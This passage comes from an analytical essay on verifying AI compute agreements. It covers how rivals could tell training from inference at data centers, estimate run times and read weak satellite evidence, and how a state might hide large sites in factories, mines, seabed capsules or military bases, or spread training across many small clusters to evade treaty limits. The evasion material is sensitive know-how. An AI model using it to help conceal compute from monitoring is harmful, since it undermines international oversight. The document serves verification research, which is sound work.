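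Company accounts don't always separate the two kinds of work either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sacra, a research firm, points out that this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers.

Most spending on R&D computing doesn't go to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, about 10% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, models that OpenAI never released and the generation of synthetic training data. The share for final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave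 chips idle more often.

If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its computing that year, or about 85,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly the capacity of Huawei's whole Horinger campus. A rival that had identified every building OpenAI used would still have to work out which chips were training the next model.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate training from inference. A developer usually first pre-trains a model to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the developer then has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Each attempt is inference, and the model may make a great many between adjustments.

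The type of training also affects how much of its peak speed a chip reaches. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

A building that runs a model around the clock could be serving customers, generating practice attempts for training the model's successor, or running coding agents for the developer's own researchers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

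The automated research that MAIM is meant to deter would itself be mostly inference, so proof that a site did no training would not show that the site was harmless.

### How long a large run takes

A training run can also be over quickly. Its length is simple to calculate:

Run time = operations needed ÷ (peak speed of the site × share of peak speed achieved)

A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size used earlier, would take about 13 days at Colossus 2 and about 180 days at Horinger. This assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, achieves 40% of peak speed and uses the whole site. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has a peak of 2.20 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, based on its capacity in June 2026, and Horinger has a peak of 1.60 × 10²⁰. The Colossus 2 run would therefore take 10²⁷ ÷ (2.20 × 10²¹ × 0.4), or about 1.14 million seconds.

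Both results depend heavily on the assumptions, and 40% is on the generous side. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions for a run of 10²⁷ operations | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% of peak, whole site | 13 days | 181 days |
| 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 26 days | 362 days |
| 15% of peak | 35 days | 482 days |
| One third of the site | 39 days | 543 days |

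Colossus 2 has grown since June, and the first figure for the site would be about 10 days using Epoch AI's end-of-November capacity estimate. The Horinger figures may be too optimistic, because Epoch AI accepts a chip's 8-bit integer speed when it compares hardware, while frontier training mostly uses 8-bit floating-point numbers.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many, before June 2027.

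Developers may well have already exceeded 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and Epoch AI might not have recorded it, since it has little data on closed models after early 2025. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the largest run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations in September 2025 and growth continued at that rate, the largest by December 2026 would be about 3.7 × 10²⁷. At its November capacity, Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in about five weeks.

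Real runs usually last longer than these minimums. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have done about 70 such runs in that time. But developers have often used better hardware to train larger models over longer periods, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to longer runs. A developer might therefore use part of a site for three months instead of all of it for two weeks. The site would look the same from above in either case and would probably still be busy with other work after the run ended.

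Capacity is more useful for ruling things out. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, Huawei would need at least about six months to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations at Horinger alone, even if it used the whole campus. An American official who saw a new building open there could therefore discount the possibility that Huawei would finish such a run at the site within weeks. A Chinese official could not draw the same conclusion about Colossus 2 from its capacity.

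If training runs keep growing, large sites may become more informative. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Colossus 2 has today. If a developer did such a run at a single site, only a few campuses would be large enough, and a rival could watch them all.

### The same megawatts, more ability

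Even if an observer knew exactly how a site was being used, a fixed number of megawatts would not correspond to a fixed level of AI ability, whether the site trained models or ran finished ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a fall of about 5 to 10 times a year. Another estimate, on Epoch AI's website, ranges from 9 to 900 times, depending on the level of performance. The estimates differ because they use different tests and periods, but all show very fast declines.

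These declines matter most for automated research. Suppose a rival needs 100 MW today to run enough AI researchers to cross MAIM's red line. If power needs fell as fast as costs, it would need about 8 MW next year and 0.6 MW the year after. It could then cross the line in a data center that other states had watched being built years earlier and no longer worried about.

Power needs probably fall more slowly than prices. Some of the drop in price could come from companies accepting smaller profits, which saves no electricity. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so most of a 13-fold fall must come from other sources, such as smaller models and better software. Smaller models use less power, so much of the decline would still carry over to power needs.

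H100-equivalents don't solve the problem either, because they measure only peak speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who tracked only 8-bit capacity would have missed more than half of the increase in agent capacity.

The amount of computing used in training is also an imprecise guide to a model's ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for its predecessor GPT-4.5's, though Epoch thinks the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Ranking the two models' ability by the size of their final runs would have put them in the wrong order.

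Large sites still matter for comparing rivals, because developers have used efficiency gains to do more. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, even as each task came to need less computing.

### How much a weak sign is worth

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how this uncertainty affects a decision. Suppose that 2% of gigawatt sites serve a state's bid for AI dominance and the rest do ordinary commercial work. Suppose also that thermal images show every hall running hot at 90% of the dominance sites and 60% of the ordinary ones.

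Out of 1,000 gigawatt sites, 20 would serve a bid for dominance, and 18 of those would show the sign. Of the 980 ordinary sites, 588 would show it too. The chance that a site showing the sign serves a bid for dominance is therefore 18 in 606, or about 3%, only one percentage point higher than for a gigawatt site picked at random. A government that sabotaged every site showing the sign would hit 588 commercial data centers to stop 18 dangerous ones, a far worse version of the false alarm Arnold describes.

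The starting estimate matters more here than the image. If a government had other reasons to think that 20% of a rival's gigawatt sites served such a bid, the same sign would raise its estimate to about 27%. Most of its concern would still come from those other reasons.

Warm roofs, spinning fans, water vapor and full parking lots all show that a site is running, so once an analyst has seen one of them, the others add very little evidence about the site's purpose. If the signs were independent, ten as strong as this one would raise the estimate from 2% to just over 50%.

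A useful sign would have to be rare at ordinary sites. A sign found at only half of the dominance sites would still raise the estimate from 2% to about 51% if it appeared at just 1% of the others.

The daily pattern of a site's heat might reveal a little about its use. Many customers sleep at night, so a site that mostly serves one region should do less work then, while a training run can continue at the same rate for weeks. HotSat-2 passes over places near noon, according to *HOTSAT-2*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database, and it should also pass near midnight, so an analyst could compare the two. But cooling units work harder on hot afternoons, and a flat pattern would probably be common at ordinary sites too, because customers may live on other continents and operators can fill quiet hours with experiments.

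A sudden decline in service would be more informative. If a developer moved most of its chips to a crash program, its customers might notice slower answers, stricter limits or higher prices while its data centers gave off as much heat as before. Outsiders could observe both the service and the heat. But ordinary shortages can look similar. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

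The strongest evidence of a site's use would come from rental contracts, the developer's internal schedules, or staff who know what the chips are running. At Colossus 2, the companies announced their rental agreements. A state hiding a bid for dominance would have no reason to do that, so its rivals would need informants or inspectors to find out who the tenant was.

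## Whether a large site could be hidden or disguised

A government that wants to hide a site's tenant might prefer to hide the whole site. This is difficult for a large site, which has to draw a lot of electricity and release a lot of heat.

A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.3 GW of total facility power, more than one and a half times San Diego's average power use. It would need several high-voltage lines or a large power plant of its own. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Because the chips have to stay well below the boiling point of water, the heat leaves at a low temperature, and removing it takes large equipment. At Google's Omaha site, a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across removes about 7.5 MW, so a gigawatt site would need about 170 of them. Cooling the site with river water that warms by 10°C would take about 31 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming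 pool every 80 seconds.

A disguise doesn't reduce the heat a site gives off, so it can only move that heat somewhere less conspicuous or give an observer an innocent explanation for it.

### Five ways of searching

Wasil and colleagues describe five ways to look for secret data centers without the suspected country's permission, and give examples of how that country might defeat each one. At 1 GW, every evasion still leaves evidence. A shell company can hide a buyer's name, for example, but the research group Forethought puts the cost of computing hardware for 1 GW at $25.6 billion in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), and spending that much would be hard to hide.

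| Method | Possible evasion | What remains at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Underground halls, or heat pumped into water | Excavation, warm water, power lines |
| Energy monitoring | A site inside a power plant | A plant that sends 1.3 GW less to the grid than its fuel use implies |
| Customs data | Domestic or older chips | Higher power use, because these chips do less work per watt |
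| Financial intelligence | Shell companies | Payments of tens of billions of dollars |
| Whistleblowers | Secrecy and a small staff | Builders, electricians and suppliers who know about the site |

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask even when the building is out of sight. They think rough energy measurements may catch only large violations, but a gigawatt site would be a large one. A government could get energy figures by spying on the grid. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth statistics by checking them against the country's energy use.

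Customs data would show a sudden surge of chips into a region whose known data centers didn't need them. This evidence is weaker in China's case, because China makes its own chips and also receives smuggled ones. Informants could reveal almost anything, but Baker and colleagues point out that the usefulness of informants depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Factories and plain buildings

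In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, the main study of underwater data centers, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) compare them with other hiding places. They conclude that an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest disguise, since deliveries and staff would attract little notice. They considered a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 MW. Larger sites are harder to disguise.

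A data center's electricity use is high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants have similar patterns, so a 10 MW data center would blend in with them. A much larger one would also blend in, since American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. But the largest of those mines uses only about 500 MW. Few industrial sites of any kind need a gigawatt, so a government could investigate each of them.

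Some of the largest aluminum smelters use as much power as a large data center. If a state filled such a smelter with chips, the power lines would look the same and a thermal image would still show a hot factory. But aluminum shipments would stop, and the chips would need fans or water pipes that the smelter never had. An analyst could notice the change by comparing older images of the site but might miss it without them, so heat alone is weak evidence of a data center in an industrial area.

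A plain warehouse would be a less effective disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers beside a building of that size would be unusual. At a gigawatt, the cooling equipment would be the most conspicuous thing on the site. A thermal camera could still record the heat from a design like Amazon's, which has no obvious fans outside.

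Shell companies can hide who owns a site, but satellite images would still show the construction. Google and SpaceX both filed documents under unfamiliar names, but outsiders connected the sites to them anyway. Where permits aren't public, the owner might stay secret for longer.

Syria once hid a nuclear reactor inside an ordinary-looking building, but the reactor had not started running, so it gave off no heat. A data center gives off heat whenever it is in use, which would make it harder to disguise.

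### Underground

At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 2,000 square meters for 10 MW, a gigawatt of computing would fill 200,000 square meters. Putting it underground with six-meter ceilings would mean removing about 1.2 million cubic meters of rock, nearly half the volume of the Great Pyramid, not counting access tunnels. Denser halls would need less digging, and an old mine might need little. Teague and colleagues think a state could pass the work off as mining, and that repairs would be much easier underground than on the seabed.

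Excavation is often visible in satellite images. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a research group that used commercial images to find new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But analysts already had reason to watch Lop Nur, and trucks leaving an unknown quarry are much less suspicious.

Once the digging stops, heat is the best evidence of an underground data center. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb a gigawatt for long, so the operator would have to bring the heat to the surface through pipes or shafts. In open country, cooling towers with no visible building to cool would be very suspicious.

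A power plant would give better cover. Many plants already release more energy as waste heat than they sell as electricity, so their cooling towers and warm rivers would not look unusual. A data hall beneath or beside the plant would also need no long power lines. The remaining evidence would be the electricity missing from the plant's sales, the chip purchases and the people involved, all of which are harder to observe from orbit.

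Geophysical sensors could in principle pick up vibrations from digging or machinery. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance but only one, by Scher and Thiergart, includes geophysical sensing. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate what size of site the sensors could detect, and they warn that a builder can suppress the signals.

### Under water

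Companies have already put small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt one off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has commercial modules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues think that a state could supply enough power to a much larger site and cool it easily, but that maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule.

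Teague and colleagues estimate how much a submerged site would warm the water around it:

Warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

In a calm lake with a current of 0.005 meters a second, a 150 MW site 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through 35 meters of depth. In summer, when only the top 10 meters might mix, the water would warm by about 2.4°C. Temperatures in the calmer ocean basins naturally vary by about 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a thermal satellite might detect the warming.

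Moving seawater hides heat much better. For a 200 MW site only 100 meters wide, Teague and colleagues find that a current of about 0.17 meters a second would keep the warming to 0.3°C, and most open coasts have faster currents. A gigawatt site would not need a much faster current, because it would also be wider. If its 500 capsules of 2 MW each stood 15 meters apart in a square, a current of about 0.25 meters a second would be enough. An infrared image that shows no warming is therefore weak evidence against a site on an open coast, even a very large one.

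Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW. But the plant discharges its heat at the surface from one point, and it probably produces about twice as much heat as electricity. A data center on the shore that discharged warm water at the surface would look more like the power plant than the capsules.

Underwater microphones would not help much either. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear a 150 to 200 MW site. A sensor that close would usually be inside the other country's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

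An underwater site would be easiest to find during construction. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which gives a rough idea of how few shipyards could make the capsules. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site would be much harder for a state to build secretly than one in a mine or a factory.

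### The military complex near Beijing

Fences, guards, bunkers and secrecy would not look unusual at a military base, and its staff are less likely to talk. The base could also generate its own power. According to Scher and Thiergart, an American naval reactor produces from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so one or two similar reactors could supply a medium-sized data center without drawing on the grid, though a gigawatt site might need ten.

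China is building a command complex about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* gives its area as 1,500 acres, ten times that of the Pentagon, and says that military experts expect it to replace an older command center in the Western Hills. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it could also shelter a secret AI data center, though he was giving a personal opinion.

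Webster argues that the complex has plenty of land, an excuse for tight security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake, Qinglong, that could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. But Webster also writes that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that a government committed to such a program would try to hide the evidence.

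These points show that the complex would be a convenient place for a secret data center, not that one exists. Some are also weaker than they look. Webster compares the site with Meta's planned "~92 acre campus" in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but the grounds of that campus, Hyperion, cover about 2,700 acres. Ninety-two acres is 4 million square feet, so the figure is probably the floor space of its buildings. The Beijing complex has room for a gigawatt site, but so do many other places.

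The lake could make a secret data center easier to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that even 150 MW would noticeably warm calm water, and a gigawatt would generally warm it more. New power lines would also be revealing, because a command center needs far less than a gigawatt.

Finding no sign of a data center should count as some evidence against one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that the complex contains a gigawatt data center and thinks a careful search of public images would reveal one 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 1%. Webster's quick review should lower it less. The analyst would expect fewer visible signs of a small underground data center, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence against one.

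Foreign inspectors could confirm or disprove the rumor, but China would be very unlikely to let them into its main command center. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this would make verification much more difficult.

### Empty halls

A state could also build a fake data center, perhaps to impress investors or rivals, or to draw sabotage away from its real sites.

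Heat can expose a simple decoy. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. One 50 MW unit had a reported start date of October 2025, and all its cooling units were installed on the roof, but they were cold in the thermal images. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the images are straightforward evidence that the unit was not running. They do not show an attempt to deceive, because finished halls often sit idle while the owner waits for power or chips.

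A more determined deceiver could install electric heaters, which builders already use to test cooling systems before the servers arrive. A megawatt of heaters looks the same as a megawatt of chips to a thermal camera. Forethought estimates that a conventional gigawatt site costs about $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. A decoy without that hardware would still cost about $12 billion, and the builder would have to explain where the supposed chips came from. Sales records and informants are therefore better than satellite images for exposing a heated decoy.

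### Computing in orbit

Companies also want to put data centers in space, where solar panels produce several times as much energy as on the ground. They are doing this openly. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, and a Chinese group has 12 computing satellites in orbit, which have run an Alibaba model. *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (Morales, 2026) describes a publicly announced Chinese effort.

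In one of Forethought's scenarios, SpaceX needs about 1,095 launches of its Starship rocket to put 4 GW of data centers into orbit. Other states would see the launches and could track the satellites, though they might not know which ones carried AI chips. Forethought expects slow links between satellites to limit early systems to inference. It also assumes that orbital data centers lose about 9% of their computing capacity a year, because nobody can replace failed chips. Forethought doesn't expect them to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 unless AI itself transforms the economy.

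### Finding a site and watching one

The Federation of American Scientists warned that finding an unknown site is much harder than watching a known one. An analyst without an address has to search a whole country.

Software may eventually help find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests mainly on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. But if a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, searching 100,000 large buildings for one hidden site would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The Federation's guide describes automated detection as mostly conceptual for now.

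Analysts looking for a gigawatt site could start with the power supply, since few places have a spare gigawatt, and then look for large cooling equipment nearby. An informant's tip would shorten the search. Once they have a location, they can check years of free satellite images to see when construction began. Demolished villages, like those at Horinger, would be easy to see in those images.

Most unmapped data centers are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 46% by December 2026, as its researchers mapped more sites. Much of the rest may be sites they have not reached yet. Some builders are open about their sites even when the chips are contraband. Tom's Hardware reports Bloomberg's estimate that 39 planned Chinese data centers would need more than 14,000 servers with restricted Nvidia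 chips, which would cost billions of dollars on the black market. The government had publicized one of these centers to attract customers and investors.

Chip records loosely limit how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and they think further work would reduce the untraced chips to roughly a million. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and networking, a million chips would use 1.5 GW, so the records alone cannot rule out a secret gigawatt site. But its owner would need about two-thirds of the world's untraced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They say nobody could rule out such sites if a state were trying to hide them, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

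## Whether training spread over many sites would escape notice

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, at the lower end of the range that worries Koopmanschap and Barten, would take about four years to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A state could shorten that by training one model across many such sites. If distributed training works well enough, the state might be able to pursue AI dominance without any building large enough to notice.

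### Why developers keep chips together

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Each group of chips takes a different share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change to predict that share better. The chips then average their proposed changes, apply the result and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange these updates several times a second.

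Each exchange carries a number for every parameter, so slow connections can make training impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so at that speed it would last roughly 5,000 years. Connections inside a modern data center are thousands of times faster.

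In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that lets sites train a model together while exchanging data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their copies into one and repeat the process. Epoch AI reports that the researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes.

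*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold. The same savings would reduce the time needed to send DeepSeek-V3's training traffic over a home connection from 5,000 years to a little over one year, and a business connection would be faster.

When training is spread over many sites, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to a descent through a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. If two copies go down neighboring valleys, their average may land on the hill between them. The resulting inefficiency grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that producing an equally good model takes 1.5 times as much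 computing on eight sites as in one data center, and might take six times as much on 10,000 sites. The inefficiency seems to be smaller for larger models.

Training with DiLoCo can make small models much worse. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used it on a small open-source chatbot project. Their model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark after pre-training, against 0.207 with standard training. It did very poorly after the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, even when they switched back to standard training for those stages. But in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that a newer version of the method did not harm later training. It matched standard training when run with eight copies of models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the chatbot result probably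 reflects that model's small size or the settings used.

### What developers have trained this way

The largest public demonstrations of training spread over many sites are still far from the frontier. The table measures training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Efficiency | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s, over the internet | Chips computing 82% of the time | 1 trillion tokens |
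| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of eight newer Nvidia chips, over the internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Google DeepMind test | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods over the same distances | Not published |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 single chips in five American data centers | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place | 1.1 billion tokens |

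Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training spread over many sites can produce a good model. It scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's centrally trained Llama 2 model of similar size, but did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on a test of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by Rahman's figures, or roughly a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

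Orion-100B was a larger model than Covenant-72B, but Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, the developer's own account, says the team stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. By then it had seen a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run showed that the system works at that size, but gave almost no evidence of how good a finished model would be.

The Google test matters because a leading developer ran it on its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the four regions communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can usually supply. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for standard training. In real experiments, the method reached 64.1% benchmark accuracy, compared with 64.4% for standard training.

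According to Epoch AI, the computing used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. It expects getting enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because volunteers and small companies would have to pool a huge number of them.

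A government that wanted a secret program would not depend on volunteers. Epoch AI's more generous comparison is with the Bitcoin network, which has about $30 billion of equipment. A major power could afford to spend that much on AI chips, which could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, close to the estimated size of today's largest. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore more reassuring about hobbyists than about states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI chips, raises the possibility that frontier training will stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

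Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because machines can generate practice attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In the INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 machines did this for a 32-billion-parameter model, with about four times as much computing power as the machines that updated it. Automated research, which consists largely of inference, should be even easier to spread out.

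### Companies that link their own campuses

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between large companies training one model across several of their own big data centers and communities pooling smaller machines over the internet. A state trying to hide a program would combine elements of both, using a government's budget to train across small sites.

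Large companies have already started to spread training over multiple sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. The companies are doing this mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity.

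Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10 GW training run spread over 23 data centers of 300 to 800 MW, placed beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. The sites would process a batch of text in about five seconds and combine their results in under a quarter of a second, so a run of 100 days would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

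Such a network would not be hard to see. The smallest of the 23 sites would have nearly twice the power of the buildings now running at Horinger. Companies would need permits to lay fiber across several states, and those permits would add to the public record. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure and engineering work.

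But linking campuses makes it harder to judge how fast a rival could train a model. Huawei would need about six months for a run of 10²⁷ operations at Horinger alone. If it could add a campus as large as VNET's in Ulanqab, the same run would take about 72 days, and an American official who looked only at Horinger would overestimate the time by months. An observer would have to add up the computing capacity of every site a developer could connect, and satellite images don't show which sites are connected or could be.

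### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart are more worried about deliberate dispersal. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state that had the chips could probably hide a site of that size. The site would be smaller than the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate satellites can reliably detect. It might not require any construction, because the world already had about 500 data centers above 10 MW. Cooling equipment might reveal the site, but some high-performance chips can use air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference in cooling.

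Twenty such sites would have 100,000 H100s and need about 120 MW in total. By the run-time formula, at 40% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would take:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

That estimate assumes no loss from spreading the work over 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a cheating state could easily afford to pay 30% more. If it made up the difference by training longer, the run would take about 190 days. If it bought more chips instead, it would need 26 sites. The loss could be larger if Epoch AI's figure for eight sites is extended to 20, which multiplies the training time by about 1.8, to about 260 days.

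The number of sites is close to what developers have already used. Covenant-72B's training used an average of 17 groups of chips at a time. But each group needed only eight chips, and Scher and Thiergart's sites would each have over 600 times as many. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier-sized model this way, so the 30% figure is a guess about an untested scale.

### Why a racing state might not bother

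The obvious reply is that dispersal hides the buildings but not the chips or the people, and it costs time. Time matters most to a state that is trying to win an open race. Rahman uses a formula that Epoch AI researchers published in 2022 for the longest training run worth doing:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chips per dollar + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

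At recent yearly rates of progress in chips (1.37-fold), methods (3-fold) and spending (3.5-fold), a competitor who starts later will overtake any run that takes longer than about 137 days. The 20-site run would slightly exceed that limit even without a penalty. Colossus 2 could do the same work in about 13 days on the same assumptions.

A run of 10²⁷ operations is probably no longer the largest. The earlier estimate for the frontier in December 2026 was about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations. To finish a run of that size in 100 days with a 30% penalty, a state would need about 700,000 H100s at 140 sites, drawing around 840 MW in total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better records could leave roughly a million chips untraced worldwide, so the state would need most of them. It would also need crews at all 140 sites, and any worker could reveal the project. Newer chips would reduce the number of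 sites, but they would be harder to obtain secretly.

If an agreement had slowed everyone else down, a state cheating on it could still produce the best model in the world with a run lasting a year or two. Rahman assumes that under strict limits chips would improve by 6% a year, software by 50%, and spending by 3%, which raises the longest useful run to 740 days. Spreading training over many sites is therefore more useful to a state evading a treaty than to one in an unrestricted race.

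### A limit of sixteen chips

A later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), covers much smaller sites. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio, 16 H100s would draw about 19 kilowatts, as much as 18 homes, so a satellite could not pick out a site that small.

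MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this proposal had a loophole. An evader could train a forbidden model on many clusters, each just under the limit. The agreement would already prohibit that, but an inspector who found one cluster might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training such a network could do. It assumes ordinary internet connections, clusters under the limit, and up to two years of training. It then multiplies the network's computing power by several efficiency factors taken from published experiments. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces useful computing by 2% to 10%, and compressing them reduces it by about 1%. Drift between copies of the model usually causes the largest loss, leaving 15% to 90% of the computing useful.

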